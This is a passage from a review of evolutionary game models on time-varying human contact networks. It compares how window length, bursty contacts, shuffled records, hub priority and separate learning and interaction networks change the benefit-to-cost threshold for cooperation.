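| 24 hours | 5,000 | 17 seconds | 67 |

At one-hour windows and g = 1,000, a conference participant reconsiders their strategy every 3.6 seconds, day and night. An average contact at this conference lasts 42 seconds, long enough for a player to compare payoffs and possibly change strategy about a dozen times. The whole run goes through the conference 17 times, about six weeks of recorded time, and each participant makes a million decisions.

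People don't change their minds about cooperating that often. If they reconsidered once a day, the 24-hour windows would need g = 1 and the one-hour windows would need g = 1/24, which the protocol does not allow. Reconsidering once a day therefore corresponds to small g, where the changing network did worse than the static one. In Reality Mining, intervals of a day, a week or a month also gave less cooperation than the static network did. At the speeds at which people plausibly reconsider, both studies indicate that changing contacts do not help cooperation, so they agree much better than their titles and abstracts suggest. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one phone record and the edge of the range that Li and colleagues explored.

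Li and colleagues present g as a general parameter for the ratio between two time scales and do not claim that any particular value describes conference participants. In reply to the objection that the time scale is artificial, they reran the game on the original time scale of the links and report that this did not alter the main finding. They add that real populations evolve on very different characteristic time scales and call for behavioural experiments with changing networks.

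However, the rerun addresses a different concern, that merging contacts into longer windows creates the gain. It uses the original time scale, presumably the badges' 20-second intervals, so no contacts are merged. But if players make at least one decision per interval, they decide at least three times a minute. Shorter intervals therefore make the speed of copying less realistic unless players skip most of them. The article mentions these runs in a clause and does not give the number of rounds per interval.

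A more charitable reading ignores the recorded times. Suppose each snapshot stands for a phase of life in which someone's contacts stay much the same, and people reconsider their strategy once a day. Then g = 1,000 means that every phase lasts 2.7 years, and the 59 hours of conference contacts become 160 years of social life. The recording supplies only the shapes of the networks and their order. That is a legitimate use of the data, but the result then no longer concerns the timing of real contacts, which was the reason for using time-stamped records.

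Large g might describe other organisms better. Li and colleagues mention microbial populations and insect societies as well as humans. Where strategies spread through rapid reproduction, many generations could pass before the contact structure changes. But all the recordings are of humans.

The other study uses more realistic decision speeds, but its longest intervals are a problem. Reality Mining contains about 143 days of data, so players who decide every two months do so only twice in one pass through it. Even a hundred decisions would take nearly 17 years, and the students and faculty in the recording would have left long before then. The recovery of cooperation at two months is therefore better understood as a result about the network's structure than as something that could happen to that group.

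### Changing contacts or fewer contacts

If the gain at large g is real, it could come from the changing contacts or from the sparseness of the snapshots, since having fewer neighbours already favours cooperation on static graphs.

The synthetic networks cannot separate the effect of having fewer neighbours from the effect of links changing faster, because lowering p causes both. If each snapshot contains a random fraction p of the links, the average number of neighbours is p times the original number, and the average turnover between successive snapshots is 2(1 − p) / (2 − p). Turnover is therefore 0.82 at p = 0.3 and 0.46 at p = 0.7.

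Li and colleagues conclude that "temporality alone" is enough to improve cooperation, because the gain remains after they shuffle the contacts. Shuffling removes the order of events but leaves the snapshots much sparser than the aggregated network, so sparseness could still explain the gain. A comparison with a static network that has as few links as a typical snapshot would test whether it does.

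Such a control has its own problem, because very sparse static networks split into disconnected groups. For example, in a snapshot of 100 people, the largest connected group might have 40. If a single cooperator converts that whole group, cooperation in a static network stops spreading there, at 40 people at most. If the network changes and a new group of 40 forms at random, it will contain about 16 cooperators, who can convert the rest. Sparse links make it easier for cooperators to take over each group, and changing links let them spread to new groups. On this account, the two effects depend on each other, so it may not be possible to separate their contributions cleanly.

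In *Temporal networks provide a unifying understanding of the evolution of cooperation*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2023) propose a theory that follows the largest connected group in each snapshot and assumes that cooperators are spread evenly over the population whenever the network changes. Real offices violate this assumption, because people return to colleagues in their own department. The theory matched simulations on synthetic networks of 200 players with an average of six neighbours, in which players could keep their own strategy and selection was weak.

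In those simulations, 30% of the links were active in each snapshot. The rule for static regular graphs under this kind of copying is b/c > k + 2, which gives a threshold of 8 for six neighbours and 3.8 for the 1.8 neighbours that people have on average in a snapshot. The rule is only a rough guide here because such a sparse network is neither regular nor connected, but it shows that having fewer active links could by itself lower the threshold a great deal.

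The average number of neighbours does not fully describe sparseness, however. In *Bursty Switching Dynamics Promotes the Collapse of Network Topologies* (2025), simulations on random regular graphs and several real networks gave a lower threshold when links switched on and off than when they were permanent. The reduction was especially clear when few links were active and the underlying network was dense. But the mean degree of the switching network did not account for the size of the reduction, so either the timing of the links or the arrangement of the remaining ones must also contribute.

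The arrangement of links matters. In the 2023 study, Li and colleagues compared changing scale-free networks with equally dense changing regular ones. On static networks, the regular graph had the lower threshold for cooperation. With 30% of links active, the scale-free network had the lower threshold at every value of g they tried, but with 70% active, the regular network did again. The longer each snapshot lasted, the sparser the snapshots had to be for the scale-free network to have the lower threshold.

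They trace this to the fixation time, the time a successful cooperator needs to convert everyone in a snapshot. A cooperator on a scale-free network is less likely to take over but does so faster if it succeeds, and speed is an advantage when the network will soon change. In denser snapshots the difference in speed shrinks, and the lower chance of success decides the outcome. *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity* (2026) also bases its explanation mainly on the fixation time, a third time scale besides the rates of deciding and of meeting. Whether twenty decisions per person on a snapshot are enough may therefore depend on the network.

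Li and colleagues found the same reversal in the sensor records. They matched every snapshot of four recordings with a random regular network that had the same number of links. With 30-minute windows for the conference and the hospital ward, and two-hour windows for the school and the office, cooperators were more likely to take over on the real networks than on the regular ones. When the windows for the same recordings were lengthened to 6 hours for the conference and the ward and 12 hours for the school and the office, cooperators were less likely to take over on the real networks. Both networks in each comparison change over time and have the same density, so the comparison isolates the effect of unequal numbers of neighbours. It does not measure how much a changing network gains over an equally sparse static one.

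Zhao and colleagues see the same gap in most earlier models, in which one changing network determines both who plays and who copies. These models therefore cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of changes in structure that can favour cooperation by themselves. A fairer comparison for the 2020 result would run the same game on each snapshot, held fixed, and average the outcomes. If the full sequence still did better than that average, the difference would be due to change.

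## How bursts, order and turnover of contacts affect cooperation

To find out which features of a contact record matter for cooperation, researchers shuffle the record, randomising some features and keeping the others, and rerun the game. Cardillo and colleagues and Li and colleagues both did this with the recordings and protocols described in the previous section, and cooperation rose after shuffling in both studies. The two groups disagree about whether changing contacts support more cooperation than a static network, but they agree that the timing of real contacts is worse for cooperators than random timing. The reason is harder to identify because every shuffle that changes the timing destroys several features at once.

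### Five ways to shuffle a record

Li and colleagues shuffled the contact records in four ways. Rewiring takes two linked pairs, A–B and D–E, and exchanges partners, so that A meets D and B meets E at the times when the original pairs met. Each person keeps the same number of partners, but departments and circles of friends disappear. Permuting times keeps the pairs and randomly reassigns the time stamps. A and B still have as many 20-second records as before, but these may now fall on different days. The total number of contacts at each moment stays the same, so lunch hours remain busy and nights empty. The combined shuffle permutes the times and then rewires the pairs. Time reversal runs the record backwards.

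Cardillo and colleagues instead put whole two-minute or five-minute snapshots in random order. The network within each snapshot stays intact, and each pair is in contact in as many snapshots as before. But a two-hour meeting in Reality Mining becomes 24 five-minute meetings scattered over five months.

| Shuffle | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Rewired pairs | Bursts and gaps on each link, partners per person | Who meets whom, groups |
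| Permuted times | Who meets whom and how often, daily rhythm | Long conversations, bursts, groups present at one moment |
| Both together | Partners per person, daily rhythm | Everything that either shuffle destroys |
| Reversed time | Bursts, groups, who meets whom | The order of events |
| Reordered snapshots | Groups present at one moment, how often each pair meets | Long meetings, bursts, daily rhythm |

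Rewiring and time reversal do not change the turnover between snapshots, which is the number of links that appear or disappear. This number does not depend on which nodes the links connect, and reversing time only swaps appearances and disappearances.

### Results of the shuffles

When Cardillo and colleagues reordered the snapshots in the Reality Mining data, cooperation reached the level of the static network at an update interval of one week instead of two months. In the reordered INFOCOM'06 data, an interval of two hours was enough. The gains in cooperation were largest at short intervals and occurred mostly in games near the border between those in which everyone cooperates and those in which everyone defects.

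This comparison isolates the effect of timing better than varying the update interval does, because players accumulate payoffs over the same number of snapshots and, on average, the same number of games.

Reordering also removes the daily and weekly rhythm of contacts, though. In the original Reality Mining record, players who update every hour do so during many hours when few people are near each other, while every hour of the reordered record mixes day and night. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that this doesn't explain the whole gain, because cooperation still rose when they permuted contact times in a way that preserved the daily rhythm. The protocols differ too much to be sure.

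Li and colleagues found that cooperation rose after the combined shuffle in all four badge recordings, for nearly all values of the window length, the number of rounds per snapshot g and the temptation b. According to the early version of their paper, the gains were marked at small g and modest at large g, and in the 2012 school record permuting the times did not increase cooperation when g was large. They attribute this pattern to the turnover per round, which is roughly the turnover between snapshots divided by g. A turnover of 0.8 is 0.08 per round when g is 10 and 0.0008 when g is 1,000. At the lower rate the network is almost static from one round to the next, so reducing turnover further changes little.

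Networks with random timing also overstate cooperation. Cooperators did better on the recorded sequence of contacts than on the static network in most of the simulations by Li and colleagues, and better still when the recorded timing was shuffled. A researcher who had only the shuffled networks would correctly conclude that cooperators do better than on the static network, but would overestimate the difference.

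### Small groups that stay together

Cardillo and colleagues attribute the low cooperation at short intervals to small groups whose members stay together. The reordered sequences fit this explanation. In them, too, cooperation averaged over all the games reached the static level at about the interval where the largest connected group included nearly everyone. Reordering makes that group larger at any given interval, because consecutive snapshots no longer show the same people together.

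The study measured how long ties persist by comparing each person's contacts in successive intervals. For each partner, it took the smaller of the two contact counts, then added these up and divided the sum by the geometric mean of the person's two totals. Someone who has three contacts with A and one with B in one hour, and one with A and three with B in the next, scores (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. The recorded contacts scored higher than the reordered ones at short intervals but lower at long intervals, since after shuffling every month contains much the same mix of pairs. The greater persistence of the reordered contacts at long intervals did not reduce cooperation, presumably because nearly everyone was connected over such periods. Persistent ties therefore seem to harm cooperation only when they hold people in small separate groups.

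The harmony game from the previous section, with T = 0.9 for a defector who meets a cooperator and S = 0.2 for the cooperator, shows how small a group has to be for defection to win. Nobody plays against themselves, so within a group a defector has one more cooperating partner than a cooperator does. Suppose that n people are all in contact with each other and i of them cooperate. Then

- each cooperator earns (i − 1) + 0.2(n − i)
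- each defector earns 0.9i

and the cooperators earn more only if i < 2n − 10. In groups of five or fewer, this never holds, so defectors always earn more. In groups of six, a lone cooperator does better than the defectors, but two cooperators only tie with them. In groups of ten or more, cooperators always earn more. The simplest case is a pair, where a cooperator earns S and a defector T. Cardillo and colleagues accordingly found that defection won in the part of the harmony game where T is larger than S, especially in Reality Mining.

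This arithmetic cannot explain all of their results. In a prisoner's dilemma, defectors earn more than cooperators in a fully connected group of any size, so cooperators gain nothing from a larger group unless it has internal structure in which they can cluster. Cardillo and colleagues mention the arrangement of links within groups as another cause, but they did not vary it separately from group size.

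### The activity-driven model

Both groups also used the activity-driven model, a simple synthetic model of changing contacts. Each person has a fixed chance of being active in a snapshot. Active people link to a few others at random, and inactive people have only the links they receive. All the links then disappear before the model draws the next snapshot. Cardillo and colleagues set each person's activity from that person's number of contacts in the recording and had each active person make two links.

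In this model, cooperation reached the static level at update intervals of one day for Reality Mining and 30 minutes for INFOCOM'06, even shorter than those for the reordered recordings.

The model overstates cooperation at short intervals because people in it never stay with the same partners. For INFOCOM'06 the average activity was 0.35, so the model gives the 78 participants about 55 links per two-minute snapshot, or 1.4 neighbours each. Over half an hour it draws 15 snapshots independently, and the average person meets about 18 different people, which is enough to connect the whole conference. If real participants stayed in the same conversations for that half hour, they would still have 1.4 neighbours each. The model reproduces people's sociability and the number of contacts, but these do not determine how much people cooperate when they reconsider their strategies often.

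Cardillo and colleagues also attribute part of the gain to how the model distributes links among people. Their explanation is unclear because they describe this distribution as more unequal than in the recordings in one passage and more even in another.

### Bursts, density and turnover

Li and colleagues argue that bursts hinder cooperation because cooperators who are active at different times cannot form stable clusters, and so cannot earn enough from each other to make up for their losses to defectors. Three cooperators who would support each other if they met regularly gain little from each other if one is active in the morning, another at lunch and another in the evening.

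The combined shuffle removes bursts, but permuting time stamps also makes the snapshots denser. Suppose that two people have a single conversation lasting ten 20-second records, in a recording with 25 equally busy hours. They are originally linked in one hourly snapshot. Shuffling the time stamps spreads the ten records over different hours, so the pair is linked in about 8.4 snapshots on average, and its turnover falls from 1 to about 0.80. With hourly windows, many people who were alone or in an isolated pair now belong to a larger group. Cooperation could rise for that reason, regardless of how bursts affect clusters.

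Reordering the snapshots, as Cardillo and colleagues did, has a similar effect because people meet more different partners between decisions. The two groups explain their gains differently but may be observing the same effect. A fairer test of bursts would randomise the gaps between contacts and keep the number of links per window fixed.

Li and colleagues use turnover to explain how window length, rounds per snapshot and bursts all affect cooperation. With one-hour windows, the recorded networks have high turnover. Shuffling them lowers turnover and raises cooperation, so they conclude that too much turnover hurts cooperators. They also conclude that too little turnover hurts, because cooperation was not highest with 24-hour windows, whose snapshots are dense and change slowly. Cooperation should then be highest at some intermediate turnover.

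Their own rewiring experiment shows that turnover alone does not predict cooperation. Rewiring leaves turnover unchanged, yet in the 2012 school record it reduced cooperation when the windows were short, because it broke up what little structure the sparse snapshots had. Real groups of friends evidently help cooperators in that setting. This seems to contradict Cardillo and colleagues, who found small persistent groups harmful, but the school players, unlike the Bluetooth players, could make many decisions within each snapshot. A local cluster of cooperators needs some rounds to convert its neighbours, as in the four-player example of the previous section.

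### A threshold for defection

Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that intermediate windows are best. They use the activity-driven model to work out when a few defectors can spread in a population of cooperators. Each person has an activity a, the chance of being active in a given snapshot, and active people make l links on average. In each snapshot, a cooperator linked to a defector becomes a defector with probability λ, and a defector becomes a cooperator with probability μ.

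Let D be the number of defectors and Q the sum of their activities. While defectors are rare, nearly everyone they meet is a cooperator. Active cooperators link to defectors and convert at a total rate of λl·E(a)·D, where E(a) is the average activity. Active defectors link to cooperators and convert them at a total rate of λl·Q. Therefore

change in D = −μD + λl·E(a)·D + λl·Q

The new defectors bring their own activities with them, and active people are more likely to be converted. Adding up these activities gives

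change in Q = −μQ + λl·E(a²)·D + λl·E(a)·Q

The two quantities grow together at the same rate when Q = √E(a²) × D, and either equation then gives the growth rate as

−μ + λl·(E(a) + √E(a²))

Defectors spread if this is positive. People have on average k = 2l·E(a) neighbours in a snapshot, so the condition becomes

λk/μ > 2E(a) / (E(a) + √E(a²)) = 2 / (1 + √(1 + Var(a)/E(a)²))

The left side is roughly the number of cooperators that one defector converts before turning back into a cooperator, and the right side is the threshold above which defection spreads. If everyone is equally active, the threshold is 1, so each defector has to convert more than one cooperator for defection to spread. If half the people are never active and the other half are active in a fifth of the snapshots, the average activity is 0.1 and the variance is 0.01, the same as the squared average, so the threshold is 2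 / (1 + √2) = 0.83. Defectors spread more easily in this case because the active people are both more likely to be converted and better at converting others.

Li and colleagues estimated this threshold for each recording at many window lengths and found it highest at intermediate windows. They argue that it is lower in short windows because people are rarely active, and lower in long windows because activity varies a lot from one snapshot to the next. Their argument has three weaknesses.

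The switching rates λ and μ are constants, so payoffs do not affect how players switch strategies. The threshold does not depend on the temptation b or the number of rounds per snapshot, and it would be the same for a harmony game. Defectors turn back into cooperators at the same rate whoever they meet, as patients recover from an infection, whereas in the simulated games a defector without cooperating neighbours has nobody to copy. Li and colleagues note that the condition matches the known epidemic threshold for this model. They report that the threshold also agrees with dynamics in which payoffs determine how a strategy's frequency changes, which supports applying it to games, but they need the constant rates to derive it.

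A higher threshold also does not necessarily make things harder for defectors, because the left side of the condition, λk/μ, changes with the window too. If a longer window raises the average number of neighbours from 2 to 10 and the rates stay the same, λk/μ becomes five times as large. A rise in the threshold from 0.83 to its maximum of 1 is small by comparison. The rates may well change with the window, but how they change is not part of the model.

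The derivation uses the variance of activity between people, but the estimate from the data measures variance between snapshots. Li and colleagues define a person's activity in a snapshot as the number of neighbours in that snapshot divided by the number in the aggregated network. They average this over everyone in the snapshot and then calculate the variance of these averages between snapshots. In the example above, where half the people are never active, every snapshot would have an average activity of about 0.1, so the estimated variance would be close to 0 and the estimated threshold close to 1, instead of 0.83.

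Conversely, the daily rhythm alone can lower the estimated threshold, even if everyone is equally active. Suppose each day has ten equally busy hours and 14 empty ones. The estimate is then 2 / (1 + √2.4) = 0.78 with one-hour windows and 1 with 24-hour windows. A short last window can lower it again. For example, the 59 hours of the Turin conference divide into a 48-hour window and an 11-hour one. If people met 90% of their eventual partners in the long window and 30% in the short one, the estimate would be 0.94. Nights and leftover hours alone could therefore make the estimate rise and then fall as the window lengthens. When a single window covers the whole record, there is no variation between snapshots, so the threshold is 1, the highest possible value, which an intermediate window can at best equal.

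Intermediate windows may still be best for cooperation, simply because short windows isolate people and long ones give them too many neighbours. The direct evidence comes from simulations that used only four window lengths per recording.

### Bursts in artificial networks

Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023), in *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks*, calculated the critical benefit-to-cost ratio for networks that switch at random times, under weak selection and death-birth copying. To separate two meanings of burstiness, they took artificial networks of 100 people with an average of 20 neighbours each and split each network's links between two new networks.

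One experiment varied how links were divided between two networks, and the population switched networks after each person had updated once on average. Cooperation did best when both networks had the same number of links. As the split became more unequal, the critical ratio rose to roughly twice its value at the even split. Su and colleagues explain that cooperators form partnerships in the sparse network, and defectors then invade when it becomes dense. Density alone probably accounts for part of the effect. With an even split, everyone always has about 10 neighbours, whereas with the most unequal split nearly all interactions take place in a network where people have 20. On regular graphs of 100 people, going from 10 to 20 neighbours more than doubles the critical ratio.

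In the other experiment, the two networks had the same density, but the speed of switching varied. After each switch, the next spell was randomly short or long. With 100 people, for example, short spells might last 10 updates on average and long ones 190, compared with 100 for every spell without bursts. The networks were in use for the same total time with or without bursts. Strong bursts lowered the critical ratio by about 20%, which makes cooperation easier. Rapid switching breaks up clusters of cooperators, but the long calm spells let them grow, and this has the larger effect.

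Su and colleagues also compare a changing network with static networks of the same kind, which the contact studies do not do. Switching between two random networks without communities made cooperation harder than it was on either network alone. Switching helped when the networks contained dense and sparse communities that swapped places. In their simplest example, half the people are connected in a star, the other half are all connected to each other, and the halves then swap structures. With 17 or more people, no benefit is large enough for cooperation on either network alone. If the network switches after each person has updated once on average, a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 7 is enough, even for large populations. Cooperators gain overall because they spread quickly through the star and lose ground more slowly in the dense half. Departments that meet on different days might resemble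 this a little, but nobody has looked for such swaps in the sensor recordings.

Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Network Modelling with Power-law Activating Patterns and Its Evolutionary Dynamics*, modelled bursts in people instead of networks. Each person alternates between active and inactive periods whose lengths follow heavy-tailed distributions, and only active people play, copy or serve as models for others. On a network where everyone has k neighbours, they derive that selection favours cooperation if

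b/c > (N − 2) / (N × [1 − (1 − p)^k]/k − 2)

where p is the share of time that a person is active. If p = 1, this is the formula for static regular graphs.

The distributions affect this condition only through p, the share of time people are active. Regular active and inactive periods with the same average lengths would give the same threshold, so the formula includes no effect of bursts as such. Inactivity also has little effect on the threshold. With exponents of 2.6 for active periods and 3.5 for inactive ones, people are active 62% of the time, which raises the threshold only from 4.02 to 4.11 in a population of 1,000 with four neighbours each. The simulations agreed with the formula for four and eight neighbours, but with 12 and 16 neighbours cooperation succeeded at lower ratios than predicted. This might be because someone with 16 neighbours has only about ten active ones at a time.

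Zeng and colleagues also ran the game on four real networks: associations among dolphins, borders between US states, retweets, and collaborations between scientists at a national laboratory. Cooperation did better when players were active 62% of the time than when they were active 49% of the time. Zeng and colleagues note that this goes against the rule that having fewer neighbours helps cooperation. These networks have only two to five neighbours per node, so inactivity probably leaves many players isolated. The simulations compare levels of activity rather than bursty with regular activity, so they cannot show that bursts help cooperation, although Zeng and colleagues conclude that their activity patterns have a positive effect.

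The study also used a network of 410 people from the Dublin gallery, but only to calculate how many neighbours active people have and how large the biggest connected group is. It ran no games on this network, and the activity periods are artificial, so the timing of the visitors' real contacts does not affect the results.

Bursts can be more harmful when they affect hubs. Aleta, Meloni and colleagues (2016), in *From degree-correlated to payoff-correlated activity for an optimal resolution of social dilemmas*, simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks of 10,000 players, who took part in each round with a probability proportional to their number of neighbours. Inactive players earned nothing and could not be copied, but they could still copy others. Hubs were active most often, but an inactive hub would copy almost any neighbour with a positive payoff. When a hub switched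 to defection this way, cooperation could collapse suddenly across the network and take a long time to recover. These collapses did not occur on random networks without hubs, so they are unlikely in badge recordings, which have few hubs. Even on scale-free networks, intermittent activity sometimes helped cooperation. At b = 3, cooperators died out when everyone was always active, but about 10% survived when activity depended on the number of neighbours.

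### Real and synthetic bursts

The synthetic results and the recordings loosely agree on how swings in density affect cooperation. Su and colleagues found that the swings hurt it. Cooperation rose when Cardillo and colleagues reordered the snapshots, but the reordering removed both the swings between day and night and the long meetings, so it is not known how much of the gain came from removing the swings.

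Li and colleagues found that cooperation rose when they removed bursts from real contact data, whereas Su and colleagues found that it rose when they added bursts to artificial networks. The two groups use "bursts" to mean different things. In the real data, each pair has its own busy spells and long gaps, while in the artificial networks all links change together, sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly. The copying rules and the strength of selection also differ.

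The density of the networks probably matters most. During calm spells, people in the artificial networks have about ten neighbours each and nearly everyone is connected, so a cluster of cooperators can grow. In contact records, most people have a few neighbours at most during a calm spell and the network is split into separate groups, so defectors can take over a small group before its members meet anyone else. If this is right, bursts should start to hurt cooperation in the model of Su and colleagues once its networks are as sparse as an hour of badge contacts, which would be easy to check. The reverse test is harder because it needs artificial contacts whose gaps match the recorded ones. *The emergence of burstiness in temporal networks* describes such networks as difficult to construct and proposes a method for building them.

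## Separating who people play with from whom they copy

In most of the simulations described so far, one changing network determines both who plays with whom and who can copy whom, so a rise or fall in cooperation could come from the changing partners, the changing role models or both. Later studies therefore build two networks from the same contact record: an interaction network, which links people who play with each other, and a learning network, which links people who can copy each other and which some papers call the replacement network.

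In real life, the people someone plays with can differ from the people they copy. For example, someone may earn most of their income from clients they see once a month but pick up their working habits from the colleague at the next desk.

Meng and colleagues, in their work on temporal interactions, let the interaction network change and keep the learning network fixed. Zhao and colleagues fix the interaction network and let the learning network change. Both use the donation game with averaged payoffs, weak selection and death-birth copying. After each round, one randomly chosen person reconsiders their strategy. Their theory extends a method that Allen and colleagues developed for a single static network.

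### Tracing strategies back to a common ancestor

If payoffs have no effect, whoever reconsiders copies a random neighbour in the learning network. A's current strategy can then be traced backwards. A copied it from a neighbour the last time A reconsidered, that person had copied it from a neighbour the last time they reconsidered before that, and so on. This path is a random walk on the learning network, and B's strategy has a walk of its own. If the two walks reach the same person at the same moment, they stay together further back in time, and A and B must hold the same strategy now because that person had only one to pass on. Mathematicians call these coalescing random walks.

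Two people are therefore more likely to behave alike the sooner their walks meet. Under weak selection, payoffs barely affect copying, so the clusters of cooperators are nearly the same as they would be without payoffs. The only remaining step is to calculate who earns more within those clusters.

Let p_ik be the chance that person i copies person k when i reconsiders, which is 1 divided by i's number of neighbours if k is one of them. Let τ_ij be the average number of moves before the walks from i and j meet, if one of the two walks, picked at random, moves at a time. Then τ_ii = 0, and for two different people

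τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_k (p_ik τ_kj + p_jk τ_ik)

One move takes one of the walks to a neighbour k, and the count continues from the new pair. For a group of 100 people, this gives 4,950 linear equations, which a computer solves quickly.

Allen and colleagues prove that τ_ij is also the expected number of rounds in which i and j hold different strategies after a single cooperator appears in a random place. One of the two walks moves only once every N/2 rounds on average, so the walks take an average of τ_ij × N/2 rounds to meet. If they have not met by the time they get back to the moment when the cooperator appeared, the chance that one of them is at the cooperator's place is 2/N, which cancels the factor of N/2.

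Suppose four people in a line, A–B–C–D, play with their neighbours and copy them. The equations give 15/7 for A and B, 23/7 for B and C, 32/7 for A and C and 39/7 for A and D, and the other pairs follow by symmetry. Averaging these values over the two ends of walks of one, two and three steps gives t₁ = 53/21, t₂ = 32/21 and t₃ = 61/21. The critical ratio t₂ / (t₃ − t₁) is therefore 32/8 = 4.

When the two networks differ, the walks still run on the learning network, because they follow the copying. The interaction network matters only for the step from a person to the partner who benefits them. For two static networks, Zhao and colleagues write the threshold as

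(b/c)* = T(2,0) / (T(2,1) − T(0,1))

Here T(n,m) is the average meeting time for two people at the ends of a path that takes n steps on the learning network and then m steps on the interaction network. Two learning steps lead from a cooperator to a rival, someone who competes with the cooperator to be copied by the same person. T(2,1) measures how different the rival's partners are from the cooperator, and T(0,1) measures how different the cooperator's own partners are. Cooperation can succeed only if the cooperator's own partners are more like the cooperator than the rival's partners are. If the two networks are the same, the formula is the one for static networks.

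In the line of four, suppose that everyone can still copy their neighbours along all three links, but that only some of the links are in use for playing. People without a partner pay nothing and receive nothing. The thresholds change a great deal:

| Links in play | Critical ratio (b/c)* |
|---|---|
| A–B, B–C and C–D | 4 |
| A–B and C–D | 2 |
| B–C | −4 |

When the pairs at the ends play, A can copy only B, who is also A's partner. If B cooperates, A will soon cooperate too and return the benefit. When only the middle pair plays, a cooperating C competes with A to be copied by B, and A loses nothing because A isn't playing. No benefit is then large enough to favor cooperation. So cooperation did best when the best-connected people left one of their learning links out of the interaction network, rather than when the two networks were identical.

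### Changing partners and a fixed learning network

In the model of Meng and colleagues, people play only with their partners in the current snapshot but can copy anyone they meet at any time in the recording. The condition for cooperation is again that a cooperator earns more on average than a person two copying steps away. Because partners change, the calculation goes round by round, combining each round's links with the probability that two walks have not yet met.

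The exact expression is long, but they simplify it by assuming that every pair of walks takes about the same number of moves, M, to meet. For a single snapshot held fixed, the threshold is then

(b/c)* ≈ Mq / ((M + 1)R − 2q)

The quantity q is the share of all link ends in the learning network that belong to people who are playing in this snapshot. It is large when hubs take part. R is the chance of coming straight back to the starting person after one step on one network and one on the other, in either order. It is large when people are likely to copy the partners they play with. (Meng and colleagues write ℓ for R.)

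They call the ratio H = q/R the hub priority of the snapshot. Dividing the formula by R shows why this one number is enough:

(b/c)* ≈ MH / (M + 1 − 2H)

The threshold rises with H and becomes negative when H exceeds (M + 1)/2. On a regular network where everybody plays with all their neighbours, H is the number of neighbours. With 100 people and six neighbours each, M is about 99 and the formula gives 6.75, slightly above the exact 6.68 because it leaves out small correction terms. Hub priority thus has the same role as the number of neighbours in the simple rule b/c > k. In the line of four, H is 1.5 when all linked pairs play, 1.33 when only the end pairs play and 2 when only the middle pair plays. The exact thresholds put these cases in the same order if a negative threshold counts as the worst.

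### Growth order and its reverse

Meng and colleagues use the Barabási–Albert model, in which a network grows one person at a time, to show that the order of the snapshots also matters. Each arrival was a snapshot in which only the newcomer and the members it linked to played, while people copied each other on the finished network from the start. The critical ratio was highest in this growth order, where the early snapshots consist of links among the future hubs. It was by far the lowest when the snapshots ran backwards, so that people with few links played first, and random orders fell in between. In the 2024 preprint, the critical ratio for the growth order was just under 20 with 20 people and three links per newcomer. The published version of 2025 reports the same pattern for networks of 10,000 people.

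Early snapshots count more because the walks eventually meet, and games played after that no longer affect the comparison between them. A snapshot's weight falls exponentially with its place in the sequence.

They then applied this to recordings from an office, a high school, an exhibition and a hospital ward, cut into snapshots covering ten minutes or more. Each snapshot lasted as many rounds as there were people, so everybody reconsidered about once per snapshot. Hub priority rose and fell irregularly in all four recordings. The thresholds for the recorded order lay within the range from 100 random orders of the same snapshots. When they sorted the snapshots from lowest to highest hub priority, the threshold fell below both the recorded and the random values in the office, the school and the exhibition. On the ward, sorting changed the threshold from negative to positive.

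Only the early part of a recording probably has much effect on these thresholds. In a well-connected group of 100, two walks need about 99 moves to meet. Each move takes 50 rounds, so they meet after roughly 5,000 rounds, or 50 snapshots. If a snapshot's weight falls at the corresponding rate, the first 150 snapshots carry about 95% of the total. With ten-minute windows, that is 25 hours. The two-week office record has about 1,650 windows, nights included, so most of it would hardly affect the result, and sorting the snapshots amounts to choosing which 25 hours come first. Meeting times on the real networks will differ somewhat, but they are unlikely to be ten times longer.

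The calculation also assumes the first cooperator appears at the start of the recording. If cooperators could appear on any day, the relevant threshold would be some average over starting points, and it would matter much less which snapshot came first. Meng and colleagues do not examine this case for the recordings.

On Meng and colleagues' synthetic random regular networks, the threshold stayed near the average number of neighbours whichever links were active, even when the links switched on in bursts with heavy-tailed gaps. On scale-free networks, it varied a lot from one bursty sequence to the next. So in this model bursts have no effect of their own, and the order of contacts matters only because some people have many more contacts than others. Sorting the links by hub priority was most effective on the dense scale-free networks, some of which have negative thresholds when static. After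 they gave each link its own snapshot and sorted the links this way, all thresholds were positive and close to the average number of neighbours.

They also repeated the analysis for public goods games, in which everyone in a conversation group plays one game together. A similar index, which is lower when hubs stay out and groups are small, again gave an order that lowered the threshold in recordings from the school, a conference and the hospital. They found that the reverse of the growth order was also better for cooperation than the growth order under other copying rules.

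### Fixed partners and changing role models

Zhao and colleagues model people who play with everyone they met during the recording but can copy only those they met in the current window. They compare this with static information, where people can copy any partner at any time.

They simulated how often a single cooperator took over, and how often a single defector did, at several benefit-to-cost ratios. They defined the threshold as the ratio at which the two were equally frequent. In the office, the high school and the village, the threshold was below the static value at all four window lengths they tried, and shorter windows lowered it more. In the village, even windows of several days lowered it.

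Temporary information still lowered the threshold, and short windows still lowered it more, when Zhao and colleagues randomly permuted the time stamps of the contacts. The same was true when they replaced the recorded contacts with a random selection of the network's links in each window. Thresholds may have differed somewhat between the recorded and shuffled versions, but neither finding required any recorded data beyond the network of who met whom.

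The gain depends on how long a window lasts compared with how often people reconsider. With ten rounds per window, the threshold was about the same as with static information or lower, and it fell further as the number of rounds grew. In models where both networks change together, by contrast, frequent switching can be harmful. The threshold should be close to the static one when the window changes after almost every decision, because over time people sample all their partners about equally, much as they would on the static network. Zhao and colleagues used 2,000 rounds per snapshot for reordered sequences on the office network, which is about 20 decisions per person. In a two-hour window, that would mean one decision every six minutes.

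### Why unequal access to information helps

Shorter windows give people fewer others to copy and make that number more unequal from person to person. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues kept the interaction network fixed as a lattice in which everyone has eight partners, and varied only the learning network. The threshold was 20.44, the value for a regular network of 25 people, whether everyone could copy all eight partners, only six, or only four. When some people could copy more partners than others, with the average unchanged, the threshold fell, and it fell further as the inequality grew.

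Their approximation explains this. For a network where everybody has somebody to play with, it is

(b/c)* ≈ (M − 1) / ((M + 1)R − 2)

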